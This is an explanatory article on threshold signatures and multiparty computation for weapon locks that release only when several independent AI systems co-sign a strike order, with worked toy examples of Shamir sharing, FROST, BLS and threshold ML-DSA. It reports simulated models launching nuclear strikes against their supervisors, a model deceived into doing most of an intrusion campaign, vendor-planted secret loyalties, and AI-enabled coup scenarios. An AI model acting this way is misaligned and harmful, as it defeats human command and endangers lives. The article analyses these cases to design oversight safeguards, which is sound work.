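# Threshold cryptography for weapons and actuators that act only when several AI systems agree

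## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Threshold cryptography divides a secret key among several holders so that a set number of them must cooperate to use it. Firms that look after digital assets use it to stop any one employee from moving a customer's funds. The same method could guard an actuator, a device that turns a command into a physical effect, such as a weapon release, a motor or a circuit breaker. The actuator would carry a cryptographic lock that opens only for a command that several independent AI systems have signed together.

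Using threshold cryptography to make weapons and actuators act only when several AI systems agree is a proposal, but its parts are older and come from fields including power-grid control, nuclear weapons and digital-asset custody. Its appeal rests on the claims that such a lock is harder to bypass than a procedural rule and that no single party controls the lock. A procedural rule is one that people or software are instructed to follow but that the actuator never checks.

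### Forces without soldiers who can refuse

A general or president who wants to seize power by force has always needed many people to carry out the orders, and some of them may refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, treats this reluctance as a crucial check on power and argues that automation could remove it. Drones and robots that fully replace soldiers will follow their software, so whoever controls the software may control the force. One of the report's scenarios requires no malicious intent from the designers. A military under pressure from a rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict.

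Partial automation of an army could be enough for a coup because, as Forethought points out, coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening. The historical part of this argument is firmer than the forecast. There were over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and mature democracies rarely see even an attempt, which Forethought attributes to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions. The forecast assumes AI well beyond what existed in April 2025, and its military scenarios mostly assume that fully autonomous forces are in wide service.

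Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that one provider's hidden sabotage cannot give anyone control of the whole force. It adds that the underlying models must also come from independent developers, because five drone makers who all build on one developer's models offer no protection against that developer. It also suggests that large groups of autonomous weapons should act only on orders that several people have approved, perhaps with a court able to veto them, and that AI systems from rival developers should monitor each other.

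Joint signing is a further step that Forethought does not propose. It makes the rival AI systems approvers as well as monitors, and it moves the check into the weapon. A rule that several officials must approve an order works only as long as the officers and software that carry out orders follow it. A lock at the actuator blocks any command that too few systems have signed, whoever sends it.

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, takes a similar view of where the check belongs. He would enforce permission outside the AI model, at the point of action, preferably in hardware that the model does not control, and he would have the weapon abort if authorization did not arrive in time. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but he says it provides no mechanism to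 ensure this. His essay argues for a design and offers no test results. Unlike joint signing, his design requires human approval for a strike that risks irreversible harm. Signatures from AI systems cannot provide that approval, so they make most sense as an extra condition on an order that a human has already given.

### Keys, signatures, hashes and quorums

A digital signature uses two numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key is a very large random number that its owner keeps secret. The owner computes the public key from the private key and can give it to anyone, because no known method can recover the private key from it in a practical time on existing computers. To sign a message, the owner runs a fixed calculation on the message and the private key, which produces a short string of data called the signature. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key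 can then run a second calculation to check the signature. The result is valid only if someone with the private key signed exactly this message, so changing even one character afterwards makes it invalid.

A weapon can check signatures without storing a secret, so signatures suit weapons that may fall into enemy hands. Someone who captures a drone and reads out its whole memory finds a public key, which cannot be used to sign anything. A valid signature proves only that someone used the signing key. It doesn't prove that the holder understood the message or was right to approve it, and this becomes the harder question when the signers are AI systems.

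In practice, signers sign a hash of the message, a fixed-length fingerprint that a public formula computes from the data. The widely used SHA-256 formula produces a 256-bit hash whether the input is one line of text or an entire AI model. The same input always gives the same hash, the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two inputs with the same hash. Forethought proposes that developers hash a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour) straight after training and keep the hash in several safe places. Checking the weights against that hash would reveal later tampering, but not a secret loyalty introduced during training, because the hash would have been computed from an already corrupt model.

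A quorum is the smallest number of members whose agreement counts as the agreement of the group. With *n* members and a quorum of *t*, an adversary must compromise *t* members to force a command through, or compromise or disable *n* − *t* + 1 to block every command. These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so raising the quorum makes the weapon harder to misuse but easier to paralyse. With five members, a quorum of three takes three to fire and three to block, while a quorum of four takes four to fire and only two to block. If all five must agree, a single broken computer can keep the weapon from firing. A threshold signature enforces the quorum mathematically. Any *t* holders of key shares can together make one ordinary-looking signature, and fewer than *t* cannot.

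### Five AI systems and one release mechanism

Suppose an armed drone carries one munition, and five developers have each supplied an AI system to help guard it. Each system runs on its own computer, which holds one share of the signing key. Strictly speaking, the computer is the signer, since whoever can use the share can sign, but it is meant to sign only when its AI system approves. At least three of the five computers must sign, and any of the ten possible trios is enough.

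A human commander orders a strike. Software turns the order into a precise message, such as one allowing a particular drone to release its munition inside a certain area between 14:02 and 14:07. All five AI systems receive this message and the evidence for it, and each decides separately whether to approve. When three have approved, their computers jointly produce one signature and send it to the drone. A lock wired in next to the drone's release mechanism checks the signature against a stored key, called the root public key, and checks that the command is fresh, meaning that it isn't a recording of an old one. If both checks succeed, current reaches the release mechanism. If only two systems approve, the drone does not release the munition.

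The lock covers only the release. The drone can take off, navigate and film without any signature, so whoever controls the rest of its software can still do harm by crashing it into something.

### Four adversaries

The hardest adversary to design against is a faction with lawful command, because it can use ordinary authority where others would have to break in. It can write the order, choose the evidence that the five systems see and decide which companies supply them. An American dispute in 2026 shows how control over suppliers can be used. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would not let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in March the department excluded the company as a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September. According to a law firm's summary, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope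 Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court accepted as reasonable the department's fear that lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and it did not require bad intent by the developer. The judges split two to one, and a California court had ruled for Anthropic in August under a different statute. The case was still open on 18 November, when the government asked the full court not to rehear it, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

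The ruling is awkward for joint signing because an AI system that can never refuse is worthless as an approver, yet that court now treats the possibility of refusal as a lawful ground for removing the system's vendor. Buyers also have other reasons to dislike refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the US military asked for an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to contract records that a lawsuit brought to light. That requirement is sensible for a general-purpose tool, but five approvers bought to the same specification would approve almost anything.

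The second adversary is a vendor, which trained the model, writes its updates, and could build in a secret loyalty. The appeals court also took this possibility seriously. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, but the judges found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates. The same could be true of any of the five developers in the example. Outside inspection offers limited help because, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out, a model's weights and code give no external sign of whether it will follow a launch order it was told to refuse. The quorum is meant to address this risk by giving each vendor only one share, which is useless without others.

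An outside intruder might steal key shares or lie to the AI systems. Lying worked in an attack that Oktenli describes, which was disclosed in November 2025. A state-linked group convinced a model that it was running an authorized defensive exercise, and the model then did most of the work of breaking into roughly thirty organizations. If a lie deceives one of the five systems, it may well deceive three.

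The last adversary is an AI system acting on its own. Help Net Security reports a simulation study of twelve models, including GPT-4o and o1, in which some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, though nobody had told them to deceive or escalate. Those models are well behind current ones and the setting was a game, so the study is poor evidence of how often a deployed system would do this, but it is enough reason to include the case. In the example, a rogue system would still need two others to sign with it, which could happen if it persuaded them or if they had the same flaw.

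### Agreement on one command, or a different job for each system

Five AI systems on one drone provide none of this protection if each does a different job. Suppose one identifies the target, another plans the route, and a third triggers the release. The third then controls the weapon by itself, and the first can cause the others to attack a bus by labelling it a missile launcher. Each system added in this way is another place to attack. In joint signing, all five judge the same complete command, and none can act on it alone.

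The command that the systems approve must cover the whole operation. Oktenli warns that autonomous operations break down into steps that each look harmless, so a control that examines single actions misses the harm in the sequence. Five systems that see only "move here" and then "scan that" will approve both, so requiring them to agree gives no extra protection.

Forethought instead proposes that several providers each equip part of the force. If five providers each control a fifth of the drones, one corrupt provider has 20 per cent of the fleet and two have 40 per cent, which may be enough given what a few battalions have done in the past. If every drone requires signatures from three of the five providers, one or two corrupt providers cannot fire any of them, but three can fire the whole fleet, compared with 60 per cent under separate control. Joint signing therefore protects better against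 a corrupt minority but worse against a corrupt majority, so its safety depends mostly on whether the five providers are independent.

### What militaries had in use by late 2026

The United States is the best-documented case of a military using frontier models from several vendors. In July 2025 the Pentagon engaged Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI workflows for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with seven firms covering its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). At the end of August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, an unclassified portal intended for more than 3 million personnel and contractors.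 An official said the aim was to prevent "AI vendor lock" (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

The Pentagon's stated reasons for using several AI vendors concern having a choice of tools, and none involves one model checking another. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called reliance on a single model a mistake because the leading developer changes every month or even every week. He also said that different models suit different missions. There are enough suppliers for a five-developer scheme, but they are more closely connected than a list of names suggests. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle both build models and provide the computing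 on which models run. If all five AI systems ran on one company's servers, that company could have influence over all of them that the quorum would not account for.

Some developers might also decline to take part. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or for high-stakes automated decisions. It is arguable whether vetoing somebody else's strike counts as directing a weapon, but a signature that helps to release a munition seems much more likely to count.

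No public example of a weapon that needs joint AI signatures has turned up. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 AI-enabled military systems from nine countries, including Israel's Lavender and the Chinese army's ChatBIT, and describes none that works this way. The 2026 reporting on the Pentagon's contracts doesn't describe one either. This is modest evidence that none exist, since the paper's table uses public data up to 2024 with one line per system, and armed forces seldom publish how a weapon's release circuit works.

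Some weapons appear to be moving instead towards control by a single AI system without outside approval. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays a June 2026 claim that ten Ukrainian drones, cut off from their communications link, picked out and attacked targets with onboard AI. It also describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July and apparently had no antenna for contact with an operator. A drone like that could not collect three fresh signatures over its target. The five systems would have to sign before launch, with less information about what the drone will find, or travel on board, where anyone who captures or services the drone can access their key shares.

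## Threshold signatures: signing with a key nobody holds whole

Each of the five computers that guard the drone needs a piece of a signing key, and each piece is useless by itself. Most threshold schemes make these pieces with the method from *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979). The paper begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open the cabinet. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. If any three of five people must be able to open the cabinet, they need ten locks and six keys each, because every pair must lack the key to some lock that the other three can open. Shamir's method instead gives each person a single number no longer than the secret itself.

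### Five points on a curve

Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola. If the secret is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, a dealer can give each signer one other point on the curve. Any three signers can then work out the parabola and find the secret. Two signers cannot, because parabolas through their two points cross the axis at every possible height. For a quorum of *t*, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree *t* − 1.

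The arithmetic is modular, meaning every result is replaced by its remainder after division by a fixed prime. With the prime 17, for example, 22 becomes 5. Dividing by 8 means multiplying by 15, because 8 × 15 = 120, which leaves a remainder of 1. Real systems use far larger primes, around 2^252 for the common signature scheme Ed25519.

Suppose the private key is 7. The dealer picks two random coefficients, say 2 and 1, and gets the polynomial f(x) = 7 + 2x + x². The five key shares are its values at 1 to 5:

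- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 15
- f(3) = 22, which becomes 5
- f(4) = 31, which becomes 14
- f(5) = 42, which becomes 8

To recover the key, signers 1, 3 and 5 each multiply their share by a weight and add the results. A signer's weight depends only on the positions of the three signers taking part. For signer 1 it is (3 × 5) / ((3 − 1) × (5 − 1)) = 15/8, which is 4 in arithmetic modulo 17, and the same formula gives 3 for signer 3 and 11 for signer 5. The sum is 4 × 10 + 3 × 5 + 11 × 8 = 143, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17, so the key is 7. Signers 2, 3 and 4 would use the weights 6, 9 and 3 and also get 7.

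Signers 1 and 3 together know only that the curve passes through 10 and 5. The polynomial 10x², which would make the secret 0, fits both values, and so does 1 + 10x + 16x², which would make it 1. Exactly one such polynomial exists for each of the 17 possible secrets, and Shamir shows that all of them are equally likely. Two shares therefore reveal nothing about the key, however much computing power their holders have. The signature schemes have a weaker kind of security, which relies on certain calculations being too slow to finish.

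### Signing without putting the key together

Shamir's own example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share, and a signing machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The machine stores no secret between uses, so Shamir reasoned that it needs no guarding against inspection. But it holds the entire key for a moment, and an altered machine could keep a copy. In the drone example, whoever ran an altered machine could fire at will after the first properly approved strike.

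A Schnorr signature avoids this because its formula involves only addition and multiplication by public numbers. A single signer with private key *s* picks a random one-time number *k*, the nonce, and publishes a commitment to it, a number from which nobody can practically work out *k*. The signer then hashes the commitment, the public key and the message together to get a number *c*, the challenge, and answers with z = k + c × s. Because *k* is secret, the answer doesn't reveal the key. When the key is split into shares, each signer can compute a partial answer from its own nonce, weight and share, and the partial answers add up to the full one.

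Let the challenge be 5, and let signers 1, 3 and 5 pick the one-time values 2, 6 and 4.

| Signer | Share | Weight | One-time value | Partial answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 2 + 5 × 4 × 10 = 202, which becomes 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 + 5 × 3 × 5 = 81, which becomes 13 |
| 5 | 8 | 11 | 4 | 4 + 5 × 11 × 8 = 444, which becomes 2 |

The partial answers add up to 30, which is 13 modulo 17. Someone holding the whole key, 7, would have used the combined one-time value, 12, to compute 12 + 5 × 7 = 47, which is also 13 modulo 17. The three signers have produced the right answer without the key ever appearing on any of their computers.

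The lock can check this answer without any secret. All the calculations use powers of 8 and keep only the remainder after division by 103. These remainders repeat every 17 powers. The root public key is 8^7, or 72. The commitments to the one-time values are 8^2, 8^6 and 8^4, or 64, 9 and 79, and their product is 81. The lock receives 81 and 13 as the signature. It computes 8^13 and 81 × 72^5. Both equal 30, so the signature is valid.

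Anyone could find the private key in this example by trying all 17 powers of 8, so real schemes need enormous numbers. The example also uses a hand-picked challenge. In a real signature, the hash fixes the challenge only after the signers have committed to their one-time values. Otherwise, a forger who knew the challenge could choose an answer first and work backwards to a matching commitment.

Reusing a one-time value is just as dangerous. If signer 1 used the value 2 again with challenge 6, its partial answer would be 242, which becomes 4. In this arithmetic, the difference between the two answers, 4 − 15, is 6, and 6 divided by the weight 4 is 10, which is signer 1's key share. An observer could therefore work out the share from two ordinary-looking messages.

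### FROST

FROST is the best-documented protocol of this kind. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies it. The document came from a research group attached to the internet's standards body, but it is informational and not a standard. With Ed25519 settings, FROST produces a 64-byte signature that an ordinary Ed25519 verifier accepts, so the lock needs no special software.

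In the first round, each signer picks two one-time values, *d* and *e*, and sends a coordinator (the computer that passes messages) a commitment to each. In the second round, the coordinator sends every chosen signer the message and the list of all commitments. Each signer hashes the message, the group's public key, the list and its own number to get a binding factor ρ. It uses d + ρ × e where the toy used a single one-time value, and returns its partial answer. The coordinator adds the partial answers and should check the resulting signature before releasing it.

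The binding factor blocks an attack on earlier schemes. A corrupt signer could open many signing sessions at once, choose its own commitments after seeing everyone else's, and combine the honest signers' answers into a signature on a message they had never approved. In the drone's case, the corrupt signer could request approval of many harmless commands and use the answers to forge a valid release order. In FROST, changing the message or any commitment changes every binding factor, so answers from different sessions can no longer be combined into a valid signature.

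The coordinator holds no secret, and the security analysis allows it to be corrupt along with up to *t* − 1 signers. A corrupt coordinator can refuse to coordinate, but the five computers can do without it by sending everything to each other. A selected signer can also make a session fail, since every signer who starts a session has to finish it. If signer 5 sends a malformed answer, the coordinator can identify it by checking each partial answer against that signer's public share key. If signer 5 goes silent, the coordinator has to notice and start again with another trio. With two saboteurs among the five, at most two attempts fail, provided that the coordinator drops each culprit and the honest computers reply promptly.

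Because the message is needed only in the second round, the computers can complete the first round before any strike order exists. This saves time, but the computers must store one-time values, and a server restored from an old backup might use one twice. Connolly and colleagues require signers to delete each pair after use. Restoring saved copies of machines is routine on cloud servers, so an operator running AI systems there would have to make sure that doing so never restores the stored values.

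Connolly and colleagues also advise signers to validate each message before signing it, which the protocol cannot do for them.

### BLS signatures, which need no conversation

BLS signatures, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, do not need these rounds. The signer turns the message into a point on an elliptic curve and multiplies that point by the private key. This uses no one-time value, so signers don't have to exchange anything beforehand and can't reuse a value by accident.

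Suppose the drone command hashes to 3 in the toy example. Signers 1, 3 and 5 multiply their shares by 3 and send 13, 15 and 7. With the same weights as before, 4 × 13 + 3 × 15 + 11 × 7 = 174, which is 4 modulo 17. The whole key would give 7 × 3 = 21, which is also 4. Anybody could divide these toy numbers by 3 and expose the shares, but on a real curve that division is too slow to be practical, and the lock checks the result with an operation called a pairing.

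Each AI system's computer can therefore send one message and take no further part. Any three valid contributions are enough, in any order, so a signer that doesn't respond does not delay the others. Every group of three produces the same signature on a given command, so the signature does not reveal which three signed.

This convenience creates a risk for weapons. A BLS contribution remains usable for as long as the command it approves. If one system approves at 14:02 and new evidence at 14:04 shows a school in the target area, its contribution can still combine with two others at 14:06. A FROST answer works only in the session for which the signer made it, with the named participants, so a late refusal by one of them can stop that session. Commands approved with BLS should therefore expire quickly.

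If the signers were in distant data centres, BLS would be perhaps a second faster than FROST, which matters little in the example's five-minute window. The difference might matter more if the signers could reach each other only through an unreliable link. The stronger argument for BLS is that its signers have no stored nonces to mismanage.

### One joint signature or three separate ones

The lock could also require three approvals without a threshold signature. Each of the five computers could have its own ordinary key, and the lock could store all five public keys and require valid signatures from any three. An aggregate signature is a middle option between these two designs. The signers have separate keys, but anyone can combine their BLS signatures on the same command into one. The combined signature comes with a list of its signers, and the lock checks it against their combined public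 keys.

| | Threshold signature (FROST) | Three separate Ed25519 signatures | BLS aggregate signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature data | 64 bytes | 192 bytes, plus the signers' numbers | 48 bytes, plus the signers' numbers |
| Public keys in the lock | one, 32 bytes | five, 160 bytes | five, 480 bytes |
| Work for the lock | one check | three checks | one slower check |
| Record of who signed | none in the signature | complete | complete |
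| What enforces the quorum | the way the key is divided | counting by the lock | counting by the lock |

With only five signers, the savings in size and work are trivial and a weapon's electronics could handle any of these designs, so the choice should depend on other differences. With separate keys, each developer creates its own, so no private key for the whole group ever exists. A valid threshold signature looks the same whether it was made by three computers or by one person who had secretly kept the complete key, so the lock would accept either.

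Separate signatures also leave better evidence after a wrongful strike. With FROST, the coordinator could log the partial answers, but three colluding signers could forge entries in that log, because by pooling their shares they can reconstruct the polynomial and compute everyone else's shares. In the toy example, signers 1, 3 and 5 could work out that signers 2 and 4 hold 15 and 14, and then leave a record that blames them. If investigators need to know which systems approved a strike, each system should also sign the order with its own key, and the lock could refuse to act without those signatures.

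A threshold signature is better when the membership changes. Shamir points out that a new polynomial with the same secret gives everyone new shares without changing the key, and that old shares don't combine with new ones. A government could therefore replace one developer without visiting every weapon to install another public key. However, enough old shares together can still produce a valid signature. Shamir says of an executive who leaves that a share is gone only when even its holder can no longer reach it. Whoever manages the shares can also change the approvers without the lock detecting it. This is convenient for a procurement office, but a faction could use it to install more obedient signers.

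For five AI systems and one lock, separate signatures seem like the better starting point unless the operator expects to replace signers often or needs to hide which ones approved. The case for threshold signatures is stronger with thousands of weapons, because each weapon would otherwise need a trustworthy way to update its list of keys.

### How many signers, and how many must agree

With n = 2t − 1, which Shamir recommends for storing a key, it takes as many signers to forge a command as to block one, three in the example. To compare other choices, suppose for illustration that each signer has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised and a 5 per cent chance of being silent when needed, and that these failures are independent.

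| Quorum | Chance that enough are compromised to forge | Chance that enough are silent to block |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Requiring four of five signers instead of three makes forgery almost forty times less likely but blocking almost twenty times more likely. Whether that is a good trade depends on the weapon's purpose. A drone that attacks planned targets can usually wait for another attempt, but an interceptor protecting a city cannot. Requiring four of seven signers makes both forgery and blocking less likely than three of five does, but it needs seven developers who are independent of one another.

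If there is also a 1 per cent chance that a single flaw or false report misleads every system at once, the chance of a wrongful command rises to about 1.1 per cent with three of five and 1.0 per cent with four of seven, so almost all of the gain from the larger group disappears.

Each share counted toward the threshold must also belong to a separate party. Shamir describes a company that gives its president three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, so that the president can sign alone. He presents this as a feature, but in a weapon it would be a hidden override, because a lock that checks only the joint signature could not detect that one party had produced it.

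### Signatures that a quantum computer could not forge

A weapon bought now may still be in service in the 2050s. FROST and BLS both depend on the difficulty of computing a private key from its public key. A sufficiently large quantum computer could do this quickly, though no publicly known machine can yet. If one appears, an attacker could take the root public key from a captured drone, compute the private key and sign release commands without access to any of the five signers. Shamir's sharing would still be perfectly secure, but it would not prevent this attack.

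The main replacement is ML-DSA, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardized. Its security rests on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, that no known quantum algorithm solves quickly. As in Schnorr's scheme, the signer's answer is a one-time value plus the challenge times the secret. But in ML-DSA all these quantities are lists of small numbers, and the size of some answers would reveal information about the secret. The signer therefore checks each answer and, if it is unsafe, discards it and tries again.

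Rejecting candidates is easy for one signer but hard for several. Celi, del Pino and colleagues explain in *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* that the group has to decide whether to reject a candidate without any member seeing it, because a rejected candidate must stay secret. Shamir's shares make this harder because they look like random numbers from the whole range, so a partial answer built from one isn't small and the member who made it cannot judge it alone.

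Their solution resembles the eleven scientists' padlocks. They split the secret into many small pieces and give copies of each piece to several signers, so that the members of any quorum together hold every piece. Three of five takes ten pieces, with six held by each signer, as with the padlocks. Each signer can then test its own contribution before revealing it. However, the number of pieces grows rapidly, to 70 for five of eight and 462 for six of eleven. Every signer's contribution must also pass the test in the same attempt, which becomes less likely as the quorum grows.

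Celi and colleagues give settings for up to six signers, with between 21 and 1,050 kilobytes of communication per signer for an average signature. *Mithril* (Celi, Delerue and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the scheme, puts the practical limit at about eight signers. It reports a signing time of 751 milliseconds for four of six signers on widely separated cloud servers. Five developers with a quorum of three fit comfortably within the eight-signer limit, as would seven with a quorum of four. The scheme's weakness for a weapon is that a signer can make a signing attempt fail without anyone being able to tell which signer did it. A compromised system could block strikes this way and make the failures look like chance, whereas FROST would expose a malformed answer.

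Schemes for larger groups have other drawbacks. In *Quorus*, by Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, the signers run the difficult step as a joint computation on hidden values. Celi and colleagues, who propose a competing scheme, say an earlier version of *Quorus* needed 23 or 79 rounds of messages for five signers, depending on the settings, in addition to preparation beforehand. If each round took 232 milliseconds, the delay that the Mithril team measured between Taipei and Virginia, signing would take roughly 5 to 18 seconds. A strike order that is valid for five minutes could tolerate that delay, though it would be slow for a website.

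The earlier version also assumes that most signers are honest, and the effect of this assumption depends on the quorum. *MPTS 2026 and the NIST Threshold Call* (Brandão, 2026) distinguishes the number of parties needed to sign from the number that may be corrupt before security fails. With a three-of-five quorum, an honest majority means at most two corrupt signers, which is also the most the quorum could tolerate, since three could sign on their own. With a four-of-five quorum, three corrupt signers would be too few to sign under the rules but enough to void the protocol's security guarantee, so requiring a fourth signature would add less protection than it seems to.

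Newer designs try to support many signers without needing many rounds. *TALUS* (Kao, 2026) does the trial and error before the message exists. About 31.7 per cent of one-time values pass the harder of ML-DSA's checks, so the signers find a usable one after a little over three tries on average and can keep it until there is a message to sign. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) reports tests with up to 32 signers. It gives a time of 5.8 milliseconds for three of five signers, compared with 0.5 for a single signer, but the version that achieved this relies on trusted hardware, which the quorum was supposed to make unnecessary. Other cryptographers have had little time to attack either design.

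Hash-based signatures are a more conservative choice, because they need only a secure hash function. In the simplest kind, the private key is a set of random values, the public key is their hashes, and the signer reveals the values that correspond to the message. Each such key is good for one signature, so schemes such as LMS and XMSS bundle many of them under a single public key. A limited supply suits a munition, which needs only one release. But hash functions deliberately destroy the arithmetic structure that FROST and BLS depend on, so there are no partial answers to add up. One simple remedy is to reserve a set of one-time keys for every group of the required size and split each key among the group's members. A three-of-five scheme needs ten sets, but a six-of-eleven scheme again needs 462. Someone must also prepare all the pieces in advance, or the signers must generate them together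 in a slow joint computation.

Separate signatures become more attractive here, since ordinary ML-DSA works for any number of signers and needs no new protocol. Three signatures at the smallest standard setting take 7,260 bytes, compared with 2,420 for one. Sending them over a slow radio link of 9,600 bits per second takes about six seconds instead of two.

### NIST's call for threshold schemes

No official standard yet specifies which threshold protocol a buyer should use. NIST published the final version of its request for proposals on 20 January 2026, after drafts in 2023 and 2025. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) calls for schemes in two classes, one for operations that NIST already standardizes and one for promising operations that it doesn't. NIST wants to collect reference material, have the public analyse it and then write a report, which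 Brandão expected in about 2027. He stresses that the call isn't a competition to select a standard.

Teams have to present a preview before they can submit a full package with a specification, working code and test results. NIST lists 26, 10 and 24 writeups for the three rounds of previews in 2026. The third round of talks took place on 30 September and 6, 7 and 13 October. The list includes FROST, a threshold form of BLS, three entries for ML-DSA (Mithril, Quorus and TALUS) and two hash-based entries (Haystack and TALH). Mithril and TALUS both declare patents or pending patents that may apply, which a defence ministry would want to settle before building either into a fleet. The January timetable called for full packages by 19 October, but NIST later postponed the deadlines and had still not confirmed new ones in November.

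A lock designer need not wait for all this. Submissions in the class for existing standards must produce signatures that the ordinary check accepts, so a lock built today to verify ML-DSA signatures would work with whichever compatible threshold protocol comes to be trusted. The signers could also change protocols during the weapon's life. A lock that verifies BLS signatures would lack this assurance, because NIST has not standardized BLS and a quantum computer could break it. NIST's responsibilities exclude national security information, so an American weapon would need approval from another part of the government even after the report appears.

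## Secure multiparty computation: reaching a decision without one trusted machine

A threshold signature keeps the key divided, but each AI system in the drone example still makes its decision on one computer. Whoever controls that computer can ignore the AI system and use the key share to approve anything. Secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result without revealing their inputs to each other, could divide the decision as well. In Andrew Yao's 1982 puzzle, for example, two millionaires want to find out which of them is richer without telling each other what they own.

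Threshold signing is a special case of secure multiparty computation in which the private inputs are key shares and the result is a signature. Brandão and Peralta define a threshold scheme as a distributed computation that runs a cryptographic algorithm without bringing the key together anywhere. Signing with FROST or BLS needs so little arithmetic that fast special-purpose protocols can do it. General protocols can compute anything an ordinary computer can, including an AI model's decision, but they are much slower.

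### Adding and multiplying split numbers

*Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) describes a common method of splitting a number into random-looking shares that add up to it. Recovering the number requires every share, unlike in Shamir's scheme. Suppose three hosts (the computers that carry out the joint calculation) are multiplying 5 by 6, again keeping only remainders after division by 17. They hold shares of both numbers and of three helper numbers.

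| Hidden number | Host A | Host B | Host C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| 3 (random) | 8 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 (random) | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 (3 × 4) | 6 | 10 | 13 |

The hosts can add two shared numbers without exchanging messages. Each host adds its share of 5 to its share of 6. The three results are 13, 10 and 5, which add up to 28, or 11 modulo 17.

Multiplication is harder because each host would need to multiply its share of one number by the other hosts' shares of the second. The helper numbers, known as a Beaver triple, avoid this problem. They are two random numbers and their product, prepared in advance so that no host knows them. Each host subtracts its shares of the random numbers from its shares of the inputs and announces the results. Together, these results reveal the differences 5 − 3 = 2 and 6 − 4 = 2. The differences don't reveal the inputs, because 3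 and 4 were random and any other inputs could have produced the same differences.

Since 5 is 3 + 2 and 6 is 4 + 2, the product is 12 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 30, which is 13 modulo 17. No host holds this sum. Each host takes its share of 12 and adds twice its share of 4 and twice its share of 3, and host A also adds the final 2 × 2. The results are 5, 16 and 9, which are shares of 13 and can be used directly in the next step.

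Each multiplication needs a new triple, because if the hosts hid two inputs with the same random number, the gap between the announced differences would equal the gap between the inputs. Anyone who knows the random numbers can add them to the announced differences and recover both inputs, so using a dealer to prepare the triples brings back a trusted party. The hosts can prepare triples jointly instead, but this takes longer.

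### Why one party can often stop the computation

Brandão and Peralta say there is an honest majority when fewer than half of the parties are corrupt, and a dishonest majority otherwise. With two parties, a single corrupt one is half, so a two-party protocol always has to handle a dishonest majority.

A protocol that relies on an honest majority can split values with Shamir's method so that any three of five shares recover them. If two computers go silent, the other three can reconstruct the missing shares and finish. A protocol that must keep secrets from four corrupt computers cannot do this, because any four shares must reveal nothing. Four honest computers therefore cannot replace a missing fifth share, and any one computer can block the decision by going silent.

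A corrupt computer can also send a wrong share. Protocols that guard against this attach a hidden check value to each number so that the honest computers notice the error, but with a dishonest majority they usually have to stop. Brandão and Peralta call this "security with abort" and note that designers may allow it deliberately because it makes secrecy and correctness easier to achieve. The corrupt computer may see the result before the others do. It could then let the protocol finish when the result is a refusal and abort when it is an approval, making its veto look like a network fault.

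### Votes and evidence that the parties keep private

The five AI systems might need to hide their votes from each other and from the government. A vendor whose model refuses an order could lose its contract, as the Anthropic dispute suggests, and secret votes would make it harder for the government to pressure vendors this way.

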